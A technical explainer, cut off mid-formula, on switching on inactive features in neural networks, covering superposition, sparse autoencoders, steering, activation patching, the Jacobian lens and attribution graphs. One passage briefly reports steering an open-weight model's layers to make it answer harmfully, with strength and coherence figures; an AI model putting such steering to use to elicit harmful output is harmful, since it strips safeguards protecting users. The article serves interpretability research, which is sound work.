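# Switching on inactive features to map how a neural network reasons about an input

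## What is a feature, and in what sense can it be hidden?

Switching on inactive features is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. A researcher gives the network an input, adds a property that is absent from its internal state, and lets the computation continue. If the answer changes, the change is a clue to the steps behind the answer. Most of this work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, though some older ideas come from work on image classifiers.

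### Layers and the residual stream

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every input, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, which vary with the input, and the units that produce them are its neurons.

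Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer reads the stream through a linear projection, computes an output and adds it back to the stream. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for more likely next tokens.

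Layers change the stream only by adding to it, so at any depth it is the sum of the original token's vector and everything earlier layers have added. An experimenter can therefore put new information into the network partway through by adding a vector to the stream, just as a layer would, and the later layers process it along with the rest. The resulting state may be one the network would never reach by itself, and an intervention can activate a dormant pathway that natural inputs never use.

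### Features as directions

Which vector should she add? The usual answer rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each property of the input corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation h is then roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here w₁ is the direction of the first feature, f₁ is its coefficient (how strongly the property is present), and so on through all d features. A feature with a coefficient of zero is inactive on that input. Some early evidence came from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studied a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and found a direction that responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

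"Feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions, leaned towards one and warned against committing too early. For practical purposes, a feature is a direction in a network's activations that represents a property or concept, however the direction was obtained.

### More features than neurons

Some neurons represent a single property, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but a network can use far more than m properties. It can represent the extra properties by letting the directions overlap. The resulting interference is tolerable because most inputs contain only a few of the properties.

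Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in a tiny network that compressed five features into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly absent, it kept more of them, with overlapping directions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, illustrates the idea with five directions that form a regular pentagon, no two of them at right angles.

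*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller case, in which a single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores two features, each either 0 or 1. A decoder reads a positive h as the first feature being on, a negative h as the second being on, and zero as neither. It fails only when both are on, because h is then also zero. If each feature is on independently with probability p, this decoder recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. A purely linear readout never recovers more than half, however rare the features are.

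The failure case matters because switching on a feature creates combinations that may rarely have occurred in the network before. If the first feature is on and a researcher switches on the second, h goes from 1 to 0 and both features disappear. Shi and colleagues also place three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so each pair has an inner product of −1/2. In that arrangement, adding the second direction to the first leaves both features reading at half strength.

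Real networks have far more dimensions, so their features can overlap less. When features vastly outnumber the m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two must be at least about 1/√m, or 1/64 for a stream of 4,096 dimensions. But related features overlap much more than this minimum. Templeton and colleagues found directions for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, so pushing along one of these directions probably also pushes partly along its neighbours.

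### From an activation to a short list

A network does not come with a list of its directions. Researchers estimate one by training a second tool, most often a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on a large sample of activations. The SAE learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its first half, the encoder, gives every feature in the dictionary a score:

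p = E(x − b_pre) + b_enc

In the notation of *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026), x is the activation, E is a matrix with one row per feature, b_pre is a bias that the encoder subtracts first, and b_enc is a bias that it adds at the end. A feature's score is high when the activation aligns closely with that feature's row. A selection rule then turns scores into coefficients, and every feature that fails the rule gets a coefficient of exactly zero.

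Three rules are common. ReLU keeps every positive score. JumpReLU, the subject of *Jumping Ahead* (2024), keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold that the tool learns during training. TopK, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied to language models, keeps the k largest scores. An invented set of five scores shows how much the choice matters:

| Rule | Setting | What survives of 4.0, 2.5, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.8 |
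|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | 4.0, 2.5, 1.2, 0.3 |
| JumpReLU | all thresholds at 1.0 | 4.0, 2.5, 1.2 |
| TopK | k = 2 | 4.0, 2.5 |

The feature with a score of 1.2 is active under two of the rules and inactive under TopK, even though the network's own activation is the same in all three rows. Whether a feature counts as inactive therefore depends on the tool as well as the network.

The second half of the SAE, the decoder, rebuilds x by multiplying each surviving coefficient by its feature's direction and adding up the results. Training penalises the error in this reconstruction. A ReLU SAE also needs a penalty on the size of the coefficients to limit how many survive, which also shrinks them all towards zero. A TopK SAE doesn't need this penalty because it sets the number of surviving coefficients directly.

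Few features are active at once. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. Even in the smallest dictionary, more than 99.97% of the features were inactive. The public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open model, select 16 of 32,768 features. Using so few features makes the reconstruction less accurate. For Claude, the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may have been missing.

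A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and selection rule as an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared SAEs and transcoders with identical architectures on an image generator and found that, for a given number of active features, transcoders were about as accurate or slightly better. Transcoders are preferable because they can replace the layer's computation, which lets a researcher calculate how strongly a feature before the layer affects a feature after it.

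In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder variant whose features can write to all later MLP layers. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which show which active features contributed to which others. The transcoder is only a rough substitute for the MLP layers. In an 18-layer test model, replacing all the MLP layers with the best transcoder preserved the most likely next token on only half of the test prompts.

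### What "hidden" can mean

Attribution graphs leave out inactive features by default. When a dictionary has tens of millions of features, this excludes nearly all of them. The excluded features are inactive for different reasons.

Most inactive features are irrelevant to the input. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for Rwanda, for example, which should be off when the model reads a page of Python code. Adding a vector easily switches it on, but the result will often reflect that vector more than the prompt.

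Suppressed features, which would be active if other features did not suppress them, are a better target. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, and found that features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A full explanation of why the model answers a question about Jordan has to mention the "can't answer" features, even though their coefficients are zero. Switching on suits this case well because it restores activity that the network would have produced without the suppression.

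Other features narrowly miss the list. Under TopK, a feature whose score falls just below the cutoff gets the same zero as Rwanda on the Python page, even though the activation supports it almost as well as it supports the weakest feature on the list. The cutoff exists only in the SAE. The network's later layers already process that part of the activation, so switching on such a feature amplifies something that is partly there. Small changes elsewhere in the network can also push such a feature above the cutoff, as Li showed.

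Some features are hardly ever active. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it stayed off over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in their smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. A researcher can add a dead feature's direction to the stream like any other, but it is hard to know what that direction represents. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the text that activates it, and here there is none.

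"Hidden" can also describe a feature that is active but never reaches the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. As the model copied, they read its middle layers with the Jacobian lens, which gives each vocabulary word a direction that, on average over contexts, makes the model more likely to say that word. The lens showed "nine" and, some layers later, "seven". Because a concept like "nine" is already active, researchers don't need to switch it on, but they can swap it for another concept. However, the lens captures only a small part of an activation, since the part that a few of its directions can rebuild never exceeded 10% of the variance.

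Finally, a concept may be missing from the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million features. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. They estimate that a dictionary needs about a billion live features before it includes one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The network may still hold the information, and so may the reconstruction, spread over several broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. But there is no single feature to switch on. This is the only kind of hidden concept that the method cannot reach directly, unless the direction comes from somewhere other than the dictionary. Missing features also distort maps built from the features that the dictionary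 does have.

### Changing the inside instead of the input

The older way to study a unit that is off is to look for an input that turns it on. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, credit Erhan, Bengio and others with introducing this as activation maximisation, and compare it to Hubel and Wiesel's experiments of the 1950s, which searched for the images that made a cell in a cat's visual cortex fire. The computer version starts from a random image x and repeatedly nudges its pixels in whichever direction raises the unit's activation a(x):

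x_new = x + ε · ∂a/∂x

The step size ε is small and the weights stay frozen. Without constraints, the procedure tends to produce noise that activates the unit but means nothing to a person, so researchers add constraints that keep the image natural. Even then, a single image may mislead, because a unit can respond to quite different things. For example, one face detector responded to lions as well as people.

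Activation maximisation can suggest what a unit detects, but it cannot explain how the network handled a particular photograph because it does not use that photograph. Switching on a feature keeps the input and weights fixed and changes the intermediate activations.

The idea that inactive units carry information about a particular input is also older than SAEs. *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability* (Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson, 2019) studied image classifiers built from ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. On ImageNet photographs, an average of 48% of the neurons in the classifier VGG16 were inactive. In a small network, the figures were 83% on handwritten digits and 81% on small colour photographs.

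For a fixed image, deleting all the inactive neurons leaves the output unchanged and reduces the network to a single linear map. But which neurons are inactive determines which linear map that is, and something in the image must have turned them off. Szymanski and colleagues therefore analysed the inactive neurons separately and extracted the image patterns behind their negative inputs. These patterns showed fine detail, and the researchers hypothesised that they are important. Their evidence was visual, and they checked against untrained networks only at the output layer.

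Pictures of what keeps a neuron off cannot show what it would have done if it had been on, so researchers have to turn it on to find out. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, starting with the claim that an activation carries some information about a property. The fifth level is the first to require an intervention that changes the network's behaviour through the proposed pathway, and the sixth requires an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Experiments with inactive features aim at those two levels, and they all test what the network would have computed from an input if a given feature had been active.

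## How is an inactive feature switched on for a chosen input?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". It probably works out "spider" on the way, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers tested this by replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the network, and the answer changed to "6". An experiment of this kind has five steps:

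1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations and next-token scores.
2. Choose a direction that represents the new concept, the layers and token positions at which to intervene, and a strength.
3. Run the same prompt again and change the activations at those places.
4. Let the remaining layers process the changed activations as usual.
5. Compare the new output, and the features in later layers, with the saved run.

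Some differences between the two runs are uninformative. Suppose an attribution graph shows that feature A excites feature B, which excites feature C, which makes a word more likely. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns (which positions each position reads from) at their values from the untouched run, so A acts on B through fixed linear weights. Switching on A then raises B almost automatically, so the real test is whether C and the word's probability also rise. Features that were inactive in the untouched run can also come on in the second run and dampen the effect, so it helps to compare features outside the graph too.

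### Where the direction comes from

If an SAE has a feature for the concept, the obvious choice is that feature's decoder vector, not its encoder row.

A difference of means needs no dictionary. The researcher collects activations from prompts that have the property and from prompts that lack it, averages each group and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) built a gender direction from at least 30 matched pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) compared 500 generated texts that display a trait with 500 that either display its opposite or were generated from an empty prompt. Contrasting two groups of texts in this way can give a direction for a concept that is missing from the dictionary, but the direction also includes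 everything else that differs between the groups.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared the two kinds of direction on Google's Gemma-2-9b-it. Adding the mean difference for "answer in JSON" (a data format) produced JSON in 98% of answers, although the prompt no longer asked for it, but every answer also began with the odd word "fastjson". Three SAE features with JSON-related labels reached 44%, 26% and 0%. For lowercase text, two SAE features whose labels had no obvious link to lowercase reached 91% and 92%, compared with 96% for the mean difference. These are single runs, but they suggest that a feature's label, which describes when the feature is active, is a poor guide to what adding its direction will do.

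### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens gets its directions from the network's own derivatives. Make a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer stream at position t and at every later position t′. For a small enough change, the shift is a matrix times the change. That matrix is the Jacobian, which holds the derivative of each number in the final stream with respect to each number in the earlier one. The J-lens averages it:

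J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average runs over t, over all t′ ≥ t and over a thousand passages of ordinary text. It produces one square matrix per layer. If W_U is the matrix that converts the final stream into token scores, W_U J_ℓ does roughly the same for the stream at layer ℓ. It has one row per token, and the row for "ant" is the J-lens vector for "ant" at that layer. To read an activation, the researcher computes

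lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

and looks at the top-ranked words. Here norm is the model's usual rescaling before the last step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

Averaging across prompts matters because a Jacobian from one prompt combines a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word with the model's use of that direction in that prompt. On the web-spinning prompt, pushing towards "spider" should raise the score of "8", so a lens built from that prompt alone would blend "spider" into its direction for "8". Spiders have nothing to do with the number 8 in most other text, so averaging largely removes the link. A swap experiment needs the two directions to be separate, because if the "ant" vector already contained some "6", a changed answer would be weak evidence about intermediate steps.

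Two older methods skip this averaging. The logit lens applies W_U directly to earlier layers, as if every layer used the final layer's coordinates, and its output becomes unreadable in the early layers. The tuned lens fits a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer and miss the steps before it. The J-lens found known intermediate concepts more reliably than either, even with an average over only ten passages. Removing its directions on multi-step questions also changed the output about twice as much as removing theirs.

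The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so almost any activation can be written as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors in infinitely many ways. The J-space is the much smaller set of activations that can be written using at most k of these vectors, with non-negative coefficients. The choice of k is somewhat arbitrary, but it is usually 25 or less. For a given activation, a search procedure finds a nearby point in this set, called the activation's J-space component. The J-space is not a linear subspace, because adding two points that each use 25 different vectors can give a point that needs 50, which is outside the set when k is 25.

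A J-lens vector also stands for a single token, and "photosynthesis" is several. The closest the lens came on one prompt was "phot". The same researchers built a substitute, the template lens, for about 12,700 common words. For each word w they averaged the activations at the end of passages that lead up to it, giving μ_w, and then computed

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ is the average over the passages for all words, Σ is the covariance of the activations and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is a difference of means again, with less weight on directions in which activations vary a lot anyway.

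### Adding and clamping

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the stream:

h ← h + αv

Clamping sets a feature's coefficient to a chosen value c. If the dictionary gives the feature a coefficient f and a decoder vector w, then

h ← h + (c − f)w

The rest of the activation stays as it was, including the part the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. An inactive feature has f = 0, so clamping it to c is the same as steering with α = c. The two differ when the feature is already active at some of the chosen positions, because steering adds the same amount at every position while clamping adds only c − f.

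If a feature writes to many layers, adding its vector at each one may count part of the effect twice. For example, some of what happens at layer 3 is already a consequence of the change at layer 2. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching, in which they compute the changed MLP outputs in advance, hold them at those values up to a chosen layer, and let the network run freely after it. This suppresses knock-on effects inside the chosen range. Their alternative, iterative patching, captures those effects by recomputing the features layer by layer, but each round of encoding and decoding adds errors.

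### Swapping two concepts

Steering towards "ant" leaves "spider" in place, and the later layers then have two animals to deal with. The coordinate swap in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* exchanges them. Let v_s be the vector for the source concept and v_t the vector for the target, and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. Then

c = V†h

h ← h + V(σ(c) − c)

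The pseudoinverse V† finds the two coefficients that best rebuild h from v_s and v_t. The function σ exchanges those coefficients.

Let v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 0.5, 3). v_s is zero in the second dimension, so the coefficient of v_t is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. v_t then contributes 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375 to the first dimension, so the coefficient of v_s is 2 − 0.375 = 1.625. Swapping the two coefficients changes the first dimension of h to 0.625 + 0.6 × 1.625 = 1.6 and the second to 0.8 × 1.625 = 1.3. The third dimension stays at 3 because it lies outside the plane of the two vectors.

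| State | Activation | Coordinate on v_s | Coordinate on v_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | (2, 0.5, 3) | 1.625 | 0.625 |
| Swapped | (1.6, 1.3, 3) | 0.625 | 1.625 |
| Swapped at double strength | (1.2, 2.1, 3) | −0.375 | 2.625 |

The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap between the vectors. Taking inner products with h instead would give 2 and 1.6, and rebuilding h from those numbers would put 2.96 in the first dimension rather than 2.

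The strength of a swap depends on the input. If "ant" starts near zero, it ends up about as strong as "spider" was. Where neither concept is present, both coordinates are near zero and the swap does almost nothing, so a researcher can apply it at every token position without disturbing most of them. But when the source concept is faint, the swap activates the target concept only faintly. Researchers sometimes double the change to compensate, which raised the number of successes from 76 to 101 in one set of 192 trials. Doubling can also push the source concept below zero, as the last row of the table shows, and the change is then no longer an exchange.

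### Borrowing a value from another input

Activation patching takes the new value from a real run. The network processes a second input on which the concept is active, and the researcher copies some of that run's state h′ into the first run:

h ← h + P(h′ − h)

The matrix P determines what is copied. If P is the identity, h′ replaces the whole state, which is whole-state patching. If P projects onto a single direction, only the activation's component along that direction changes. Nobody has to guess a strength, because the network itself produced the copied value. But whole-state patching also copies everything else that the site holds about the second input, so you can't tell from a changed answer which part was responsible.

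Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the matrix P. The researcher starts with a hypothesis, for example that some part of the state at a given site holds "which animal", and pairs the web-spinning prompt with a second prompt that asks for the colour of the insect that lives in an anthill. If the hypothesis is right, copying only the "animal" part from the second run into the first should produce "6", because the question comes from the first prompt and the animal from the second. DAS writes P as RᵀR, where R has k perpendicular rows of length one. Gradient descent adjusts R over many such pairs to make the answers predicted by the hypothesis more likely, while the network's weights stay frozen. The researcher then tests the learned R on new pairs.

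DAS can find a concept that no single neuron or dictionary feature represents. But it searches for whatever produces the predicted answer, so it can succeed through a dormant pathway.

### Releasing a suppressed feature

A suppressed feature does not need anyone to add it. In an attribution graph, a feature's score is the sum of what earlier features send it. If feature s has activity a_s and a link of weight w_s to the target, then

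p = Σ a_s w_s

and setting one suppressor's activity to zero changes the target's score to p − a_s w_s. Since w_s is negative for a suppressor, the score rises. Suppose other features send a "can't answer" feature +2.5 in total and a feature for familiar people sends it −3.5. Its score is −1 and it is inactive. Ablate the familiar-person feature and the score becomes 2.5. If the cutoff is 1, the "can't answer" feature comes on, at a strength that follows from the network's other activity.

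That makes release the gentlest way to switch a feature on, but it usually has side effects. The Michael Jordan features that help suppress "can't answer" may also be needed to produce "basketball", so removing them can both release the refusal and take away the answer. Steering the "can't answer" feature directly, while leaving the Jordan features in place, helps separate the two effects. The sum is also exact only in the simplified model behind the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features on 20 prompts, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence implied by their graphs.

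### Choosing the layer and the positions

The intervention has to come after the network has computed the original concept and before it has finished using it. J-lens readings are mostly noise in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers and show only the next token in the last few, so the useful range runs from about 38% to 92% of the way through. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering in middle and late layers favoured words closer in meaning to the intended concept than steering in early layers did. Xie intervened about four-fifths of the way through. There is no standard layer, and the best one depends on both the method and the model.

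The position of the change matters because a transformer of this kind reads from left to right, so a change at one token can affect only that token and later ones. The model can't infer "spider" before it has read enough of the description. Researchers intervene on every token in the prompt or, if they know where the model assembles its answer, on the last token only.

Steering a long answer raises a further problem, since the push is repeated for every new token. Xie found that constant steering with an SAE feature could produce output such as "Since Since Since". He let the strength fade instead:

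α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

The variable t is the number of generated tokens, and ω and k set how fast the intervention weakens. On maths problems, the starting weight was 600 for Gemma-2-2b and 400 for Gemma-2-9b, and the weight fell to about 1 within eight or nine tokens. For a question with a one-word answer, a single intervention on the prompt is enough.

### Why a small push may do nothing

Small changes to a network's activations often have little effect on its output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that when one prompt's activation is gradually moved toward another's, the output barely changes for most of the way and then switches abruptly. This did not happen in networks with random weights, and the switch became sharper with training and model size. *Interim research report* found these flat regions, or plateaus, in GPT-2 around real activations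 but not around random ones.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how far an activation must move to noticeably change a later layer. They rotated the activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded how much the second-to-last layer changed. The change stayed near zero for small angles and then climbed. They defined the plateau-breaking angle as the angle at which the change crosses half of the largest change that the weaker of two directions could produce.

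The network was more sensitive to plausible feature directions than to mixtures of them. The researchers modelled the response as a function of Σ wᵢ|fᵢ·v|^p, where v is the push, each fᵢ is a candidate direction and wᵢ is the network's sensitivity to it. With p = 2, a mixture of two directions is as effective as either one alone, once each is scaled by its own sensitivity. With a larger p, the mixture needs a bigger push for the same effect. The median p was 2.30 for differences of means and 2.19 for SAE features, compared with 2.02 for random directions, and values for differences of means stayed above 2 in all six models. The gap is small in practice, since at p = 2.3 an even mixture of two directions with equal sensitivities needs a push only about 5% larger. The true figure may be higher, because the candidate directions are probably imperfect copies of the network's own.

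These plateaus may be error correction that cleans up interference between overlapping features, or they may reflect a learned robustness to noise. Either way, a single weak push that changes nothing is not evidence that a feature is irrelevant. *Finding features in transformers* also describes earlier work in which the network suppressed small pushes along SAE directions, so using an SAE dictionary does not avoid the problem.

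A researcher also can't compare two features fairly by moving the activation the same distance along each. In the Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim experiments, the most sensitive directions were, by one measure, about 70 times as sensitive as the least. The sign of the change matters too, and *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites an experiment in which removing an SAE feature changed the output much more than doubling it, although both changes move the activation the same distance.

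### Why a large push breaks the text

Before each layer reads the stream, the network rescales it to a standard size. If αv is much longer than h, rescaling leaves almost nothing of h. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that when v is added at every position, the final scores approach

LN(v)W_Uᵀ

as α grows, where LN is the rescaling step. The prompt has dropped out of the formula. With their "maths" vector at a strength of 200, likely next words included "algebra" and "Pythagorean", and with "joy" they included "happiness" and "laughter". By then the experiment reveals what the vector stands for and nothing about how the network handles the prompt.

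The decline begins well before that limit. In a simplified model, the probability of most words related to the concept rises with α and then falls as a few words gain most of the probability. The α at which it peaks varies by prompt. Prediction error on ordinary text grows roughly in proportion to α² when α is near zero, and levels off once the output no longer depends on the input. Tests on eleven language models mostly matched these patterns.

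The range of usable steering strengths can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes attempts to make the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B behave harmfully on 313 prompts by steering its first 16 layers. At a strength of α = 1, all 313 answers were coherent, but only one was harmful. Only 63 were coherent at α = 3, and 4 at α = 5. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) likewise found that prediction error rose and coherence fell in Qwen3.6-27B as a constant push grew stronger.

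### Reporting a range of strengths

The value of α means little by itself, since it depends on the length of v and the length of h. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the relative size of the change instead:

ρ = ‖h_new − h‖ / ‖h‖

where h_new is the activation after the intervention. Many effective settings had a modest ρ, and larger values more often came with broken text. The measure also allows comparisons between methods. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered Gemma-2-9B at layer 2 with the prompt "The other day I met someone who". A 30-degree rotation towards poverty made the model continue with a man who had no money for food, and a 20-degree rotation towards "female" gave a woman with earrings. Those rotations correspond to a ρ of about 0.52 and 0.35, which are large changes to an activation, yet the text stayed readable.

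Researchers who want to control a model look for one good setting. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then choosing the lower strength that best brings out the concept while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) varied α from −2 to 2 and used the largest value at which the effect was still increasing. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) describes a search over 28 layers and eight relative strengths from 0.05 to 0.5, or 224 combinations. Strong pushes in the middle layers gave the most control but reduced coherence the most. It was easy to steer calm prose into a storm and harder to steer stormy prose back to calm.

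Picking the best setting is risky when mapping how a network reasons, because it selects for the result the researcher hoped to see. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc". They often switch on inactive features at well above their typical activations, and they usually report the layer range with the largest effect. They suspect that they need such high activations because their features capture only part of each mechanism. This is plausible, but high activations could also work by overwhelming the network.

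A sweep helps to tell these apart. If "6" replaces "8" over a wide range of strengths while the rest of the output stays sensible, the network is probably using "ant" as it would use any animal. If "6" appears only just before the text becomes incoherent, the evidence for this is much weaker. The sweep should include negative strengths because *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites work reporting that some concepts respond in reverse.

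## Which of the many inactive features should be switched on?

The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Testing each inactive feature separately would take nearly 30 million runs for a single prompt, and trying different layers or strengths would take even more. Researchers therefore need a shortlist. To make one, they usually start with the active features, which they can arrange in an attribution graph.

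### Building an attribution graph

Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", an 18-layer test model puts a probability of 65% on "basketball". To trace this answer, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLP layers with their transcoder. Whatever the transcoder gets wrong on this prompt they add back as a fixed error term, so that the activations and the output match the original exactly. As in their interventions, they freeze the attention patterns, and here they freeze the rescaling factors too. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own cutoff, and the link from an earlier feature s to a later feature t is a simple product:

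A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t), with w_(s→t) = e_tᵀ J d_s

Here a_s is the activity of s, d_s is the vector that s writes to the residual stream, and e_t is the encoder row of t. The matrix J maps a change in the stream at the layer where s writes to the resulting change at the layer where t reads, including effects through the frozen attention heads but not through the MLP layers. If s writes to several layers, w sums the contributions. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. On the Jordan prompt, one set of paths runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. Another runs from "Michael Jordan" to basketball features, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

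Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of links, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every link, rescale the links into each node so that they sum to one, and put the results in a matrix N. The influence of one node on another along paths of every length is then

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

If X supplies 0.6 of Y's input and Y supplies 0.5 of the output's input, the path through Y adds 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) to X's influence on the output. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the links that account for about 98% of what remains. On one prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes. Raising the node threshold to 95% left 236.

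An inactive feature has a_s = 0, so all its outgoing links are zero, however large their weights. Its incoming links can be nonzero, and a researcher who already suspects a particular feature can add it to the graph by hand. But attribution graphs are useful largely because they can reveal mechanisms nobody had thought of, and adding features by hand loses that advantage.

Freezing attention also hides any feature that matters only because it directs attention elsewhere, whether or not the feature is active. For example, when a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph links the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

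Links in the graph can be negative, which gives one kind of clue about inactive features. In an image generator, *DifFRACT* traced negative links from active features that suppress a competing concept. Switching the image to that concept required changing both the features for the current concept and the features suppressing the competing one, which steering a single feature doesn't do.

### Comparing two prompts

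Ameisen and colleagues mainly address this by running a second prompt on which the missing feature is likely to be active. When they compared prompts about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin, they studied only the features active on at least one prompt in each pair. This cuts millions of candidates to a manageable number, and the second run also provides a natural activation value for each one. However, researchers have to think of the right contrast first, and two prompts rarely differ in only one respect.

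Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested a version of this on a large scale, using Google's Gemma-2-2B and a public dictionary of about 2.5 million features. The attribution graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" had 1,182 features. They measured how these features responded to a handful of further prompts about the same concepts, then grouped the features by what they responded to.

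The extra prompts matter because one prompt can be misleading. One feature was active on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it looked like a detector for "is". On the other prompts it was active on "is", "the" and "as", usually just before "capital", so it probably makes the model say "capital". The procedure put 458 features into eight groups, including "Texas", "Austin" and "say Austin".

They then ran a prompt about a city in another state, suppressed the groups for that city, its state and its capital, and amplified the matching groups from the Dallas graph. Features for Texas are normally inactive on a prompt about Chicago, for example, so amplifying them switches them on. Over all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, the model named the intended capital in 72.8% of cases. With random features, matched for number and layer, the rate was 0.7%. With the features that had the most influence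 in the two graphs, it was only 4.2%, probably because many of them are needed for any question about a capital. A high influence score in one prompt is therefore a poor reason to switch a feature on in another.

In other domains, the method succeeded in 77.8% of swaps between fictional characters and their authors, 41.7% of swaps between products and company founders, and 18.9% of swaps between paintings and the painters' first names. Random features never succeeded in more than 7.6% of swaps.

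A swap counts as a success if any combination of the city, state and capital groups works at any of the strengths tried (the random features had a similar search). Amplifying all three groups was the best choice for only 15% of the state pairs. Where the success came from the capital group, the experiment pushed the model directly towards the answer. The 72.8% figure is good evidence that the groups are named correctly, but weak evidence that the model passes through the state on its way to the capital.

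### One ablation away

Ameisen and colleagues also suggested a remedy that needs no second prompt, which is to ablate the active features one at a time and collect the inactive features that each ablation turns on. They called such a feature "one ablation away" from being active, but did not test the idea.

Li worked out how to predict these features without running every ablation. The setting is an SAE at one layer and a second SAE at the next. Let u be the coefficient of an active feature in the first SAE, and let W_j be the derivative of feature j's encoder score in the second SAE with respect to u. Setting u to zero then changes the score by approximately

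Δp̂_j = −u W_j

An ordinary attribution graph, which Li calls the standard graph, adds these changes to the coefficients of features that were already active and leaves all the others at zero:

ẑ_standard = z + P Δp̂

where z holds the coefficients before the ablation and P is a mask that keeps only the features active at that point. The margin graph adds the changes to every score, active or not, and then applies the selection rule again:

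ẑ_margin = TopK(p + Δp̂)

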